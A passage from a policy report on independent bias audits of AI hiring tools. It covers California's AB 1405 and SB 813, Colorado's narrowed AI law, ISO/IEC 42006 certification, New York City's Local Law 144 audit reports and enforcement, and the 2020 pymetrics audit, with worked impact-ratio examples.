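The law only partly protects auditors' independence. The audited company can still choose the auditor, and reasonable payment does not by itself count as a conflict of interest. Auditors may not evaluate a system that they materially helped to design or run. People who held significant responsibility for the audit's subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months may not join the audit. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking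 part in it.

Under AB 1405, auditors must give the company a signed report that covers the scope, results and evidence, along with any fixes they consider appropriate. The report must also identify anything in scope that they did not assess and any material gaps in their access. Disclosing those gaps would have helped readers of ORCAA's report on HireVue. But the company has no duty to publish the report, so it could still quote the report's most favorable sentence and withhold the list of gaps.

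SB 813 creates a second, voluntary status. By 1 January 2028, the same agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). They may accept a market-rate fee from the company they assess, but neither payment nor its amount may depend on the result. They must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and changes in their funding, though not on what they found at each company.

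A company might pay for such an assessment because it could help in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, where an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The agency has yet to write the criteria that will determine whether verifiers examine bias. The law refers only to "risks", and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* presents it as a safety measure.

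### Colorado's retreat

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have done more about bias than either California law, but it never took effect. It would have required developers and deployers to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to complete regular impact assessments. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, before the old law was due to start on 30 June (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

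Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The remaining requirements are mainly transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026). The law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says a lawsuit by the AI developer xAI could delay that date.

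The remaining duties concern single decisions more than the system as a whole. An older applicant can learn why the tool rejected her and may be able to correct a mistake in her data, but finding out whether the tool rejected older applicants more often than younger ones requires comparing many decisions. Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules* reports that deployers must keep records for three years. The evidence may therefore exist, but nobody has to analyse it. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and a court case could force deployers to disclose the records.

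### Certifying a management system

Companies can also ask an outside body to certify their AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines they use to run their AI work. The international standard for these systems is ISO/IEC 42001. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that issue the certificates.

ISO/IEC 42006 builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. Under the general standard, certifiers may not sell advice on management systems, and a person who has given a client such advice must wait two years before auditing that client. For AI, ISO/IEC 42006 also requires certifiers to allow enough time for the audit and to make sure that their audit teams, and the staff who review the teams' work, understand AI and the risks it poses to people. An accreditation body, usually a national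 one, checks the certifier. The client still selects and pays the certifier, so this arrangement would get a 2 for independence.

A certificate shows that the company has a working procedure for managing AI risks, but not that any particular product is unbiased, because the company decides which risks are acceptable. Suppose the company with the screening tool requires a bias assessment before each release. Its staff calculate and record an impact ratio of 0.70, and a manager accepts the risk in writing. The company has followed its procedure, so it could deserve its certificate even though the tool still rejects too many people in group B.

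Certifiers also work from samples. If a company has 12 AI systems and the auditor picks three at random to check whether staff followed the procedure, the auditor has a 75% chance of missing the screening tool. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certified companies to put the certification mark on a product or use it in any way that suggests the product itself has been certified. An employer who sees the mark in a vendor's brochure should ask what the certificate covers and separately request the tool's selection rates.

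### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. The companies agree to watch for risks, put safeguards in place and have outsiders check them, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. An independent committee of each company's board is to oversee the findings and the response.

Two companies could keep this promise with assessments of very different rigour. As Desai points out, the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help a developer design its controls, agree to a narrow scope and then report that the controls work. In the audits it covers, California's AB 1405 will forbid the auditor from helping to design the controls, but not from agreeing to a narrow scope.

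Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assurance, as her article discloses. Stricter qualifications would keep out some of its competitors. Anyone can check her point about the missing definitions against the accord, whatever her motives. Her proposed remedies deserve more caution, because an established firm can meet requirements for accreditation, independent quality review and minimum qualifications more easily than a new one.

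Desai describes the accord as a commitment about safety. Her main example of a finding is a cybersecurity flaw, and she does not mention discrimination. Unless a company includes bias among the risks its controls address, an audit could meet the commitment without comparing results for different groups of people.

### Should auditors need a licence?

A licence would go further than California's register, because auditors would have to prove their competence before they could work. Licensing is usually compared with accountancy. Citizen Portal reports that at a hearing on AB 1405, the head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, argued that business depends on audited financial statements and that registered auditors could create similar confidence in AI. A licence also gives an audit firm a reason to refuse a client who asks for a false report, because the state could end the firm's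 business for signing one.

The California Chamber of Commerce told the same hearing that the bill was "premature" because the field lacks objective standards for judging auditors. The objection has some merit. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) favours outside assessment in principle but calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend. An examination for auditors might reward them for learning a method that researchers soon abandon. It would also have to avoid treating one definition of bias as the right answer.

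The objection is weaker against rules of conduct, because forbidding auditors to review their own work or requiring them to list what they could not see does not depend on better measurement. Some of the skills auditors need are also already clear. Any bias auditor should be able to calculate an impact ratio, explain why a result from 200 applicants is weak evidence, and notice when a log leaves people out.

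Cost is a more serious problem for small auditors. In 2025 the state agency estimated that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The final law lets the agency charge fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If all 189 organisations that Costanza-Chock and colleagues found in the field registered and split the estimated cost equally, each would pay about $26,000 to $53,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a three-person consultancy might give up. Licensed accountants also have an easier route under AB 1405, because they can satisfy its independence and reporting rules largely by following their own profession's rules, which were not designed for finding bias in AI.

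Both sides of this debate have money at stake. BABL AI, which sells AI audits, announced its support for the bill on its own site (Werner, 2025, *BABL AI Supports California's Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill*). A register could make its services look more official and discourage new competitors. The Business Software Alliance, the software industry's trade group, was among the bill's opponents (*Assembly Bill 1405*, 2025), and its members could face more demanding audits.

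The best evidence on licensing, from Gujarat, is discouraging. Gujarat certified its auditors and could strike them off, but they still filed false reports while hardly anyone rechecked their measurements. California may have the same problem, since AB 1405 has the agency investigate when it receives a complaint. The client of a lenient auditor has no reason to complain, and a rejected applicant will probably never see the report. That leaves the auditor's employees, whom the law protects if they report misconduct. A licensing scheme would therefore also need random rechecks, as in Gujarat's reform.

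## Reporting the findings: lessons from New York City's bias audits

A rejected applicant who gets to see an audit report, or an employer deciding whether to buy the tool, should be able to tell which system the auditor tested, on whom and with what result. The example below shows what a usable report contains, using an invented audit of the tool that screens applicants for customer-service jobs.

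| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and version | Version 5.1, in use since 2 March 2026, with a cut-off score of 62 |
| Scope | The tool's decisions on customer-service applications at one employer, but not the recruiters' later decisions |
| Data source and period | Every application from 2 March to 31 August 2026, which the auditor copied directly from the decision log |
| Missing data | 60 further applicants did not state their group; the tool selected 15 of them |
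| Tests | Impact ratio and two-proportion test, as set out in a plan dated 9 February |
| Results | 150 of 500 selected in group A and 105 of 500 in group B; ratio 0.70, z = 3.3; ratio between 0.60 and 0.85 allowing for missing data |
| Limits | No access to the raw training data; only 31 applicants declared a disability, too few to test |
| Auditor's interests | The employer chose the auditor and paid in advance; no other business between them; the employer could remove only trade secrets from the report |
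| What the developer changed | New label (customers' problems solved) in place of managers' ratings; on the same applicants, version 5.2 selects 136 and 119, a ratio of 0.88 |

The company would probably prefer to publish only the 0.88 in the last row. The auditor should keep the original 0.70 next to it, because version 5.1 was used to assess real people for six months. The report should also give the cut-off score, because an employer who raises it to 75 is in effect using an unaudited tool.

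*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) recommends that audit reports also name the people at the company who reviewed the results and explain how the company decides what to change. The advice is based on audits that employers and vendors have published because of New York City's Local Law 144.

### What Local Law 144 requires

The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. It bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated employment decision tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Vendors have no duties under the law, partly because a city has little power over software companies based elsewhere.

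The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to produce a simple output, such as a score or a ranking, and that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, interprets that word narrowly. The law applies only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions from other evidence. It does not cover an employer that gives the tool's score 40% of the weight and an interview 45%. As Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance*, two employers can use identical models and only one may need an audit.

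According to *Auditing Work* (2024), by Groves and colleagues, an independent auditor under this law is a third-party expert with no financial stake in the employer or the product's success. The employer still chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that would score 2 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale. The auditor needs no licence or certificate.

For a tool that selects people, the auditor must report each group's selection rate and impact ratio. The groups are the two sexes, seven categories of race and ethnicity, and the 14 combinations of these, so a full audit has 23 impact ratios. The groups do not include age or disability. The auditor must also report how many people the calculations leave out because their sex or ethnicity is unknown.

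A tool that only gives scores has no selection rate, so the auditor instead reports a "scoring rate", the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. An earlier draft of the rules compared average scores. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that neither measure can reliably detect bias, because neither covers the whole range of scores. For example, if 100 people from each of two groups apply and 50 in each group score above the median, the ratio of the scoring rates is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, of whom 16 come from group A and 4 from group B, the ratio of the interview rates is 0.25. The researchers worked for Holistic AI, which later carried out about a fifth of the published audits, so their criticism was unlikely to serve the firm's commercial interest.

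Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.30 can publish that figure and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The Council was relying on publicity, expecting that applicants would avoid employers with poor results and that employers would then demand fairer tools.

An auditor can produce all the required figures from a spreadsheet of applicants' sex, ethnicity and results, without examining the tool. The law does not require information about what the tool predicts, how the developer gathered the data or which other models it rejected. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam and colleagues propose accountability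 and risk criteria that go beyond the required figures and that they consider prerequisites for a rigorous analysis of impact ratios.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because employers post their reports in many different places and the researchers knew of no public list kept by the city. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool for one kind of job. Eleven auditing firms produced them. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for more demanding audits, but the researchers published their data and code so that others can check the results.

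In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Every low ratio involved race, either alone or combined with sex. Gerchick and colleagues found that in 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-White applicants had less than four-fifths of the rate for White applicants. The rest showed no clear pattern.

The 53% is not the share of tools that discriminate, because a ratio can fall below 0.8 by chance. A full audit has 23 ratios, and some of the groups are tiny. If a tool selects half of all applicants regardless of group, it will still select fewer than 12 people from a group of 30 about one time in ten, which puts that group's ratio below 0.8. With five groups of that size, the chance of at least one low ratio is about 41%. To rule out chance, a reader has to run a significance test on the published counts.

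Wright and colleagues found only nine ratios below 0.8 among 386 in 13 early reports. That is less at odds with the 53% than it seems, because Gerchick and colleagues counted audits rather than ratios. If low ratios occur at random at the rate Wright and colleagues found, about 42% of audits with 23 ratios each will have at least one.

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, which comes from real use of the tool. Another 16% used test data, which the rules allow when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. Some of the test data could not have revealed any bias. Gerchick and colleagues found test data in which applicants' scores came from a random-number generator, and a test in which every group had the same selection rate. Random scores give large groups nearly equal selection rates, however the tool treats real people.

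Historical data has problems too, because an auditor may pool data from many employers that use the same tool. Suppose a pool contains 10,000 applicants from each of two groups, and the tool selects 5,000 from one and 4,800 from the other, a ratio of 0.96. One employer in the pool might have set a high cut-off and selected 40 of 200 applicants from the first group and 20 of 200 from the second, a ratio of 0.50. That employer could still post the pooled audit, with its ratio of 0.96, on its website. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer whose website they were reading. A total can also hide gaps between kinds of job.

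Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, add that the law sets no limits on where the data comes from or how old it is. The mix of ethnic groups in some published audits made them doubt that the applicants were from New York. They recommend using only data from the past 12 months of hiring relevant to the city. They sell auditing software, but the recommendation is sensible regardless.

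They also want to abolish the rule that lets auditors leave out any group below 2% of the data. The rule can exclude more people when auditors combine race with sex. People of two or more races make up about 3.4% of New York's population, so an auditor whose data matched the city's population would have to report on them. But multiracial women make up 1.8% of the population and multiracial men 1.6%, so the auditor could leave out both groups.

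### Figures that are hard to interpret

Even the impact ratio, a simple calculation, varied between reports. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, so the ratio should never exceed 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1. Some auditors had a reasonable motive for using another comparison group. If the most selected group has only 10 people and the tool selects 8 of them (80%), a group of thousands with a selection rate of 50% gets a ratio of 0.63. One audit appears to have avoided this problem by choosing the comparison group only from groups that made up more than 2% of the data. A reader can follow either method if the report explains it.

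For some tools, being "selected" is a bad outcome. HackerRank, which sells programming tests, had auditors examine a system that detects plagiarism. If such a system flags 4% of group A and 8% of group B, the usual formula gives group B an impact ratio of 1 and group A a ratio of 0.50, which wrongly suggests that group A is at a disadvantage. Gerchick and colleagues left these audits out of their analysis of impact ratios.

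They also found unexplained identical results in reports from different employers. The employers may have shared pooled data, which is legal, but a reader could easily mistake two copies of one analysis for separate evidence. In other reports, the selection rate did not match the numbers of people in the same table, though rounding may explain some of these mismatches.

Basic facts were often missing. Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date the employer first used the tool in 86% of the audits, although the law requires it, and they could not identify the job in 62%. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers or auditors had posted the new report at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. Where both reports survived, the lack of version numbers made it hard to tell whether the ratios had changed because the tool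 had changed.

Companies drew confident conclusions despite this. One tool's dashboard rated every result green based only on test data. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when the sex or ethnicity of most applicants was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything. They recommend that auditors give an overall verdict only under published guidelines, so that readers know what a tool has to do to pass.

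### How much missing data can hide

In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or ethnicity was unknown, and in several there were far more unknown applicants than known ones. The usual practice is to leave these people out and calculate the ratio from everybody else. Gerchick and colleagues instead worked out how far the missing people could move each ratio. For any one group,

lowest possible selection rate = known selected / (known applicants + unknown applicants)

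highest possible selection rate = (known selected + unknown applicants) / (known applicants + unknown applicants)

A group's selection rate is lowest if all the applicants whose group is unknown belong to it and the tool rejected them, and highest if they all belong to it and the tool selected them. Dividing each of these rates by the rate of the most selected group gives the range for the impact ratio.

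Suppose a tool selected 50 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group, the group of another 50 applicants is unknown, and the top group's selection rate is 0.55. The report would give a ratio of 0.50 / 0.55, or 0.91, which looks fine. The lowest possible rate is 50 / 150, or 0.33, and the highest is 100 / 150, or 0.67. The true ratio could be anywhere from 0.61 to 1.21. A ratio above 1 would mean this group was selected at a higher rate than the supposed top group.

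In the audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70% of the ratios had a lower bound below 0.8. This is not an estimate of how many tools are biased, because the lower bounds are calculated as if the missing people all belonged to one group. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is extreme.

They therefore also tried assuming that the unknown applicants are divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. If the group in the example makes up a fifth of the known applicants, it gets 10 of the 50 unknown ones, and the range shrinks to between 0.83 and 0.99. Across the audits, the share of ratios with a lower bound below 0.8 fell to 28%. Gerchick and colleagues doubt that this milder assumption holds, since people who decline to state their ethnicity may differ from those who state it. An auditor could report both ranges. If the range extends below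 0.8 even under the milder assumption, the data cannot support a claim that the tool meets the four-fifths rule.

For very small groups, the bounds are so wide that the reported ratio means almost nothing. If a tool selected two of a group's four known applicants, 20 others are unknown, and the top rate is still 0.55, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.15 to 1.67.

Auditors can often narrow the range without learning anyone's ethnicity, because the tool's log records what happened to the unknown applicants. Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to publish those results, which the law does not require. Suppose the tool selected 25 of the 50 unknown applicants in the example. At worst, the group includes all 25 who were rejected and none who were selected, which gives a rate of 50 / 125 and a ratio of 0.73. At best, it includes all 25 who were selected and none who were rejected, which gives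 a rate of 75 / 125 and a ratio of 1.09. The range narrows from 0.61 to 1.21 down to 0.73 to 1.09, as long as the top group is large enough for its own rate to stay about the same.

The invented report at the start of this section has only two groups, so each unknown applicant must belong to one or the other, and both groups' selection rates depend on which. In the worst case for group B, the 45 unknown applicants who were rejected all belong to group B and the 15 who were selected all belong to group A, which gives a ratio of 0.60. The opposite case gives 0.85.

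### Employers that publish nothing

Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although an industry report found that more than 98% of them use software to track applicants. Wright and colleagues explain why these figures don't show that nearly all of these companies are breaking the law.

In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. After checking the students' finds and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. They call the situation of the other employers "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot tell whether the employer is obeying the law. An employer without a report might

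- use no such tool,
- not know about the law,
- have decided that the law does not cover its tool,
- still be looking for an auditor,
- have an audit and be withholding it,
- send its notices to applicants by post or email, or
- have put the documents where nobody can find them.

Some of these employers are breaking the law and others are not, so nobody can calculate a rate of compliance. If the law covered 30 of the 391 employers, 18 reports would mean 60% complied. If it covered 300, the figure would be 6%. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but had decided not to use them for jobs in New York, which suggests the law can change employers' behaviour even when they publish no report.

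The sample came largely from employers that had hired Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses. The students also did not apply for jobs, so they could not have seen any notice given only to applicants.

Some employers appear to withhold bad results. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covers and then declined to post it. Auditors also thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, which is hard to reconcile with nine low ratios out of 386. One employer took down a report with low ratios for two groups before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

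An employer can save money by withholding a report. The fine is $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.60 gives rejected applicants evidence for one. Federal agencies have become less of a threat since they abandoned their guidelines on the four-fifths rule, but applicants can still sue.

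Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the city before using a tool, and that the city publish all audits in one place and keep the old ones. This would make reports easier to find and harder to replace quietly. An employer could still decide that the law does not cover its tool and register nothing. The city could close much of that gap by requiring every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement explaining why it does not need one.

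### What the auditors experienced

Between July and December 2023, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law, most of them in the auditing business. The interviews help explain how some of the flaws in the published reports arise, but they can't be used to estimate how common each problem is, because some auditors refused to take part and the large consulting firms were not yet doing these audits.

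Getting data was among the hardest parts of the audits. The employer has to commission the audit, but the vendor often holds the data and has no duty to hand it over. Confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers also made data harder to get. One auditor described having to be aggressive with a vendor to get the necessary data.

Once auditors had the data, they still had many ways to make a tool look fair. The same auditor pointed out that a dishonest auditor could easily pick the rows that gave "stellar results", because the city's guidance hardly mentions sampling. Some auditors guessed applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names, which the rules forbid. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half of its applicants were women, since about half of Americans are. If the client made the same assumption about the people its tool selected, the impact ratio would be 1 regardless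 of whom the tool selected.

Other clients argued that they could not be biased because they did not collect data on ethnicity. When a result was poor, clients tended to say first that they must have sent the wrong data. A reader of the final report would want to know if they then sent different data, so the auditor should record every dataset received and the reason for any replacement.

The interviewees also disagreed about what an auditor is. Some prepared companies for an audit, some calculated the figures, some advised on reducing bias, and others certified that somebody else had done the audit properly. Several did more than one of these jobs. An auditor who advises a client on its data can probably get better data, as one interviewee argued, but may later have to judge the results of that advice. For this reason, American law forbids firms that audit public companies' accounts from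 selling those clients certain other services. Some employers had another in-house department do the audit and called it independent. A reader can spot such arrangements only if the report describes the auditor's other work for the client.

One auditor said that the audits had given companies a single document about their AI system and had got staff talking about how to use it responsibly. These benefits were inside the company, though, and the interviews produced no evidence that applicants were better off. None of the reports that Wright and colleagues collected explained enough to help a job seeker decide whether to apply.

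### Enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. DCWP had not followed its own workbook for such checks or consulted the city's technology office.

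Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. All 32 companies had published something, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that publish no audit.

DCWP depended mainly on complaints, and few reached it. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to report a problem with a hiring tool, 75% of their calls never reached the department. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. A low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying. Applicants also cannot see how much weight an employer gives a score, so they can rarely tell whether the law covers the tool.

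DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to record complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits every year, consult the technology office, and interview companies and watch their tools at work where appropriate. It declined to study why it gets so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. The Comptroller concluded that DCWP has the power to investigate on its own initiative but rarely uses it, whereas Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives it no such power.

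Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and conducted the ones in which Gerchick and colleagues found unexplained duplicates. DLA Piper advises employers. Both firms gain customers if employers expect tougher enforcement, but their accounts of the Comptroller's findings agree.

The department changed direction in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, reports that the city has given the department more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. It lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that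 Levine has also said the city will regulate AI partly by enforcing existing laws. The new division could be especially useful for bias audits, because checking them takes people who can recalculate a ratio and notice when data is missing.

The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study and a public report on how automated employment decision tools and other algorithms affect employees. That study could examine what the audits leave out, such as how recruiters use the scores and what happens to older or disabled applicants. Stricter enforcement of Local Law 144 would probably bring more and better reports, but an employer could still comply by publishing a ratio of 0.30 and keeping the tool.

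## A worked case: one hiring system examined in 2020 and again in 2026

A good impact ratio can also mislead, even when it is calculated correctly. In 2020, computer scientists from Northeastern University read the code behind pymetrics' hiring tests and concluded that the company's check for bias worked. In 2026, another team published an analysis of about 4.2 million job applications and found that, for dozens of jobs, the company's models had recommended Black or Asian applicants much less often than others.

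### How pymetrics built a screening model

Employers that used pymetrics had applicants play 12 short games based on psychology experiments. One game involves popping balloons and is meant to measure appetite for risk. The games have no right answers. Software turns the way someone plays into 64 numbers, and a model uses these to estimate how well the person would suit a particular job.

Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how the company made such a model.

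1. The employer and a pymetrics analyst chose employees who were good at the job, usually 50 to 100 of them, and those employees played the games.
2. A pymetrics data scientist drew a comparison group from past players, chosen to resemble likely applicants.
3. An algorithm learned to tell the good employees from the comparison group.
4. The data scientist tested the model for bias on a reference group, typically more than 10,000 past players who had stated their sex and ethnicity.
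5. Pymetrics released the most accurate model that passed. If none did, the analyst could go back to the employer and reconsider which employees to use.
6. After release, pymetrics said, it repeated the test on real applicants and replaced any model that failed.

The label here is "resembles the people this employer considers good", so the employer's favouritism could enter at the first step. Pymetrics relied on the fourth step to catch it. A model passed if it satisfied the four-fifths rule for every group at two cut-offs, one that usually separated the top half of scores and one that separated the top 30%.

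The software also used the reference group to search for a model. It tried many combinations of features and favoured those that predicted well and had a high impact ratio in that group.

### The terms of the 2020 audit

Northeastern and pymetrics signed a contract in March 2020, and the team did the audit that summer. Pymetrics paid for it through a grant to the university, and all the instalments arrived before the team delivered its findings. The team had considered working for free but decided against it because only people with another income could afford to do unpaid audits, and because graduate students would have worked without pay.

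Pymetrics knew that the auditors would examine how it trained and tested models and that they might use invented data, but it did not know which tests to expect. When the auditors asked for technical help or more data, they did not explain why. This secrecy depended partly on trust, because the auditors did all their analysis on a virtual machine that pymetrics had set up.

If the auditors found a problem, pymetrics had 30 days to fix it before the auditors could discuss it in public. The company could review their documents, but the auditors had the final say and could publish unfavourable results. Only source code, data and internal manuals were confidential. According to Wilson in *Algorithm Audits*, the contract, budget and work plan are online, along with the lead auditor's agreement not to work for the company's competitors.

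Wilson, Mislove and colleagues on the audit team were the only authors of the final report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, but they removed the section on model training at the company's request. The team and pymetrics later agreed to write *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* together, and four of its eight authors worked for the company. That paper states that pymetrics contributed to the background, design and discussion but did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results.

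The auditors would score 2 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, the same as ORCAA at HireVue, but they had much stronger rights to publish, and readers can check the contract.

### Five questions and what they left out

| Question | What the auditors did | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly to two sexes and five ethnic groups? | Read the code | Yes |
| Do the models use sex or ethnicity as an input? | Read the code and checked the training data | No, and there were no obvious stand-ins such as postcodes |
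| Can faulty or dishonest training data get a biased model past the check? | Tried to do it | They could not |
| Would the company's safeguards catch human error or misconduct? | Examined the review procedure | Probably |
| Does the way pymetrics prepares data make the bias test misleading? | Tested how it fills in missing values | Not to any important degree |

The team agreed beforehand not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or the groups, or the decision to test models only after training. It also agreed not to test combinations of groups, such as Black women. Pymetrics had been interested in these, but worried that choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard regulators did not set could lead to a legal dispute.

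The auditors did not examine back-testing or models that pymetrics had customised for particular clients. They also did not ask whether the games measure anything that matters for a job, which they considered outside their expertise as computer scientists.

For the code review, pymetrics supplied eight notebooks, documents that combine code with its results. One was the blank template that its data scientists start from. Six came from finished client projects. Of these, pymetrics picked five at random from the previous six months and included the sixth because that client had asked for extensive changes to the bias tests. The eighth came with all the data from a finished project, and the auditors spent most of their time on it.

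Apart from one heavily modified notebook, the code was consistent. The auditors also watched a pymetrics data scientist train, test and release a model, to confirm that the company used this code. But they had to assume that pymetrics had drawn the sample honestly, and the sample was small. If one project in ten departed from the standard code, a random sample of five would include none of them 59% of the time (0.9⁵). An auditor could reduce both problems by asking for a list of every project and drawing a larger sample from it.

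### Trying to defeat the bias check

The auditors imagined a client that wanted a biased model and was willing to lie. This client could control only the data on its own employees. It might submit data only from white men, or have one employee play the games 50 times and present the results as those of 50 people.

The team invented employee data of this kind and ran it through the code. In some cases the software could not find a model that satisfied the four-fifths rule, and the process stopped. In others it found a model that passed despite the skewed data. Every path through the code led to the bias test, so the team never got the software to approve a biased model.

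This is good evidence that a client could not bypass the test. It is weaker evidence about whether the test was adequate, because "biased" here meant biased in the reference group.

### The missing-data test

Players sometimes skip a game or lose their connection, and pymetrics filled in the missing values with the median for all players. That could be unfair if some groups have more missing values or play differently. Black players in particular did tend to have more missing values, and many features were distributed differently across groups.

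The auditors first compared seven methods of filling in missing values. They took the 8,120 players with complete data from the 10,786 in the reference group, deleted between 10% and 50% of the values, and checked how well each method restored the original pattern. A decision tree, which predicts a missing value from a player's other values, did best, and filling in the median did worst.

The auditors then repeated the bias test on the model pymetrics had chosen, using each method to fill the gaps in the reference group. The impact ratios barely changed. The model passed under every method, even with a cut-off that only the top 20% of scores would clear. The auditors concluded that the weakness was real but had not distorted the result.

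Finally, they trained new models with each method, but their two accounts of this step differ. According to the audit team's own report, the decision tree produced the fairest model at the cut-off for the top 20%, but it identified only 68% of the good employees, against 75% for the original. The extra trees method raised this share to 77% and matched the original on three other measures of performance. In the report, the team suggests that extra trees may be the best choice but warns that the result might not hold for other data.

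The jointly written paper reports that the auditors could not find a model that outperformed the original in fairness or predictive performance, and omits the figures "for brevity". The differences are small, and no alternative was clearly better at everything. However, the paper does not mention that the team found a fairer model at one cut-off, or how much less accurate that model was.

### A check that employees could skip

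A client could not avoid the bias test, but nothing in the software stopped a pymetrics data scientist from training a model, skipping the test and uploading the model for use. The system that received the model did not repeat the test, because the company assumed its data scientists were trustworthy.

Pymetrics relied on people to fill this gap. The data scientist had to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions, copy in figures such as each group's pass rate, and explain any departure from the standard procedure. A second data scientist then reviewed the notebook and the checklist before release. Wilson and colleagues thought this gave reasonable protection against carelessness, and noted that two people would have to conspire to release a biased model on purpose.

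The auditors also thought an automatic block would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to build because data scientists need freedom to adjust models. That seems too pessimistic. The receiving system could score the reference group with each new model and refuse any model whose ratio was below 0.8, however the data scientist had made it. This block would still need a procedure for customised models, but it would not depend on a colleague continuing to read answers carefully after many reviews. The auditors do not report how often the second reviewer sent a model back, which would have helped show whether the review was more than a formality.

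With these qualifications, the auditors stated that pymetrics had passed.

### Four million applications, position by position

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, had data on the results of Pymetrics' development process but no access to the process itself. The company gave them records of 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. They counted applicants as selected if the model recommended them. They did not know whom the employers hired, but considered applicants without a recommendation very likely to be rejected.

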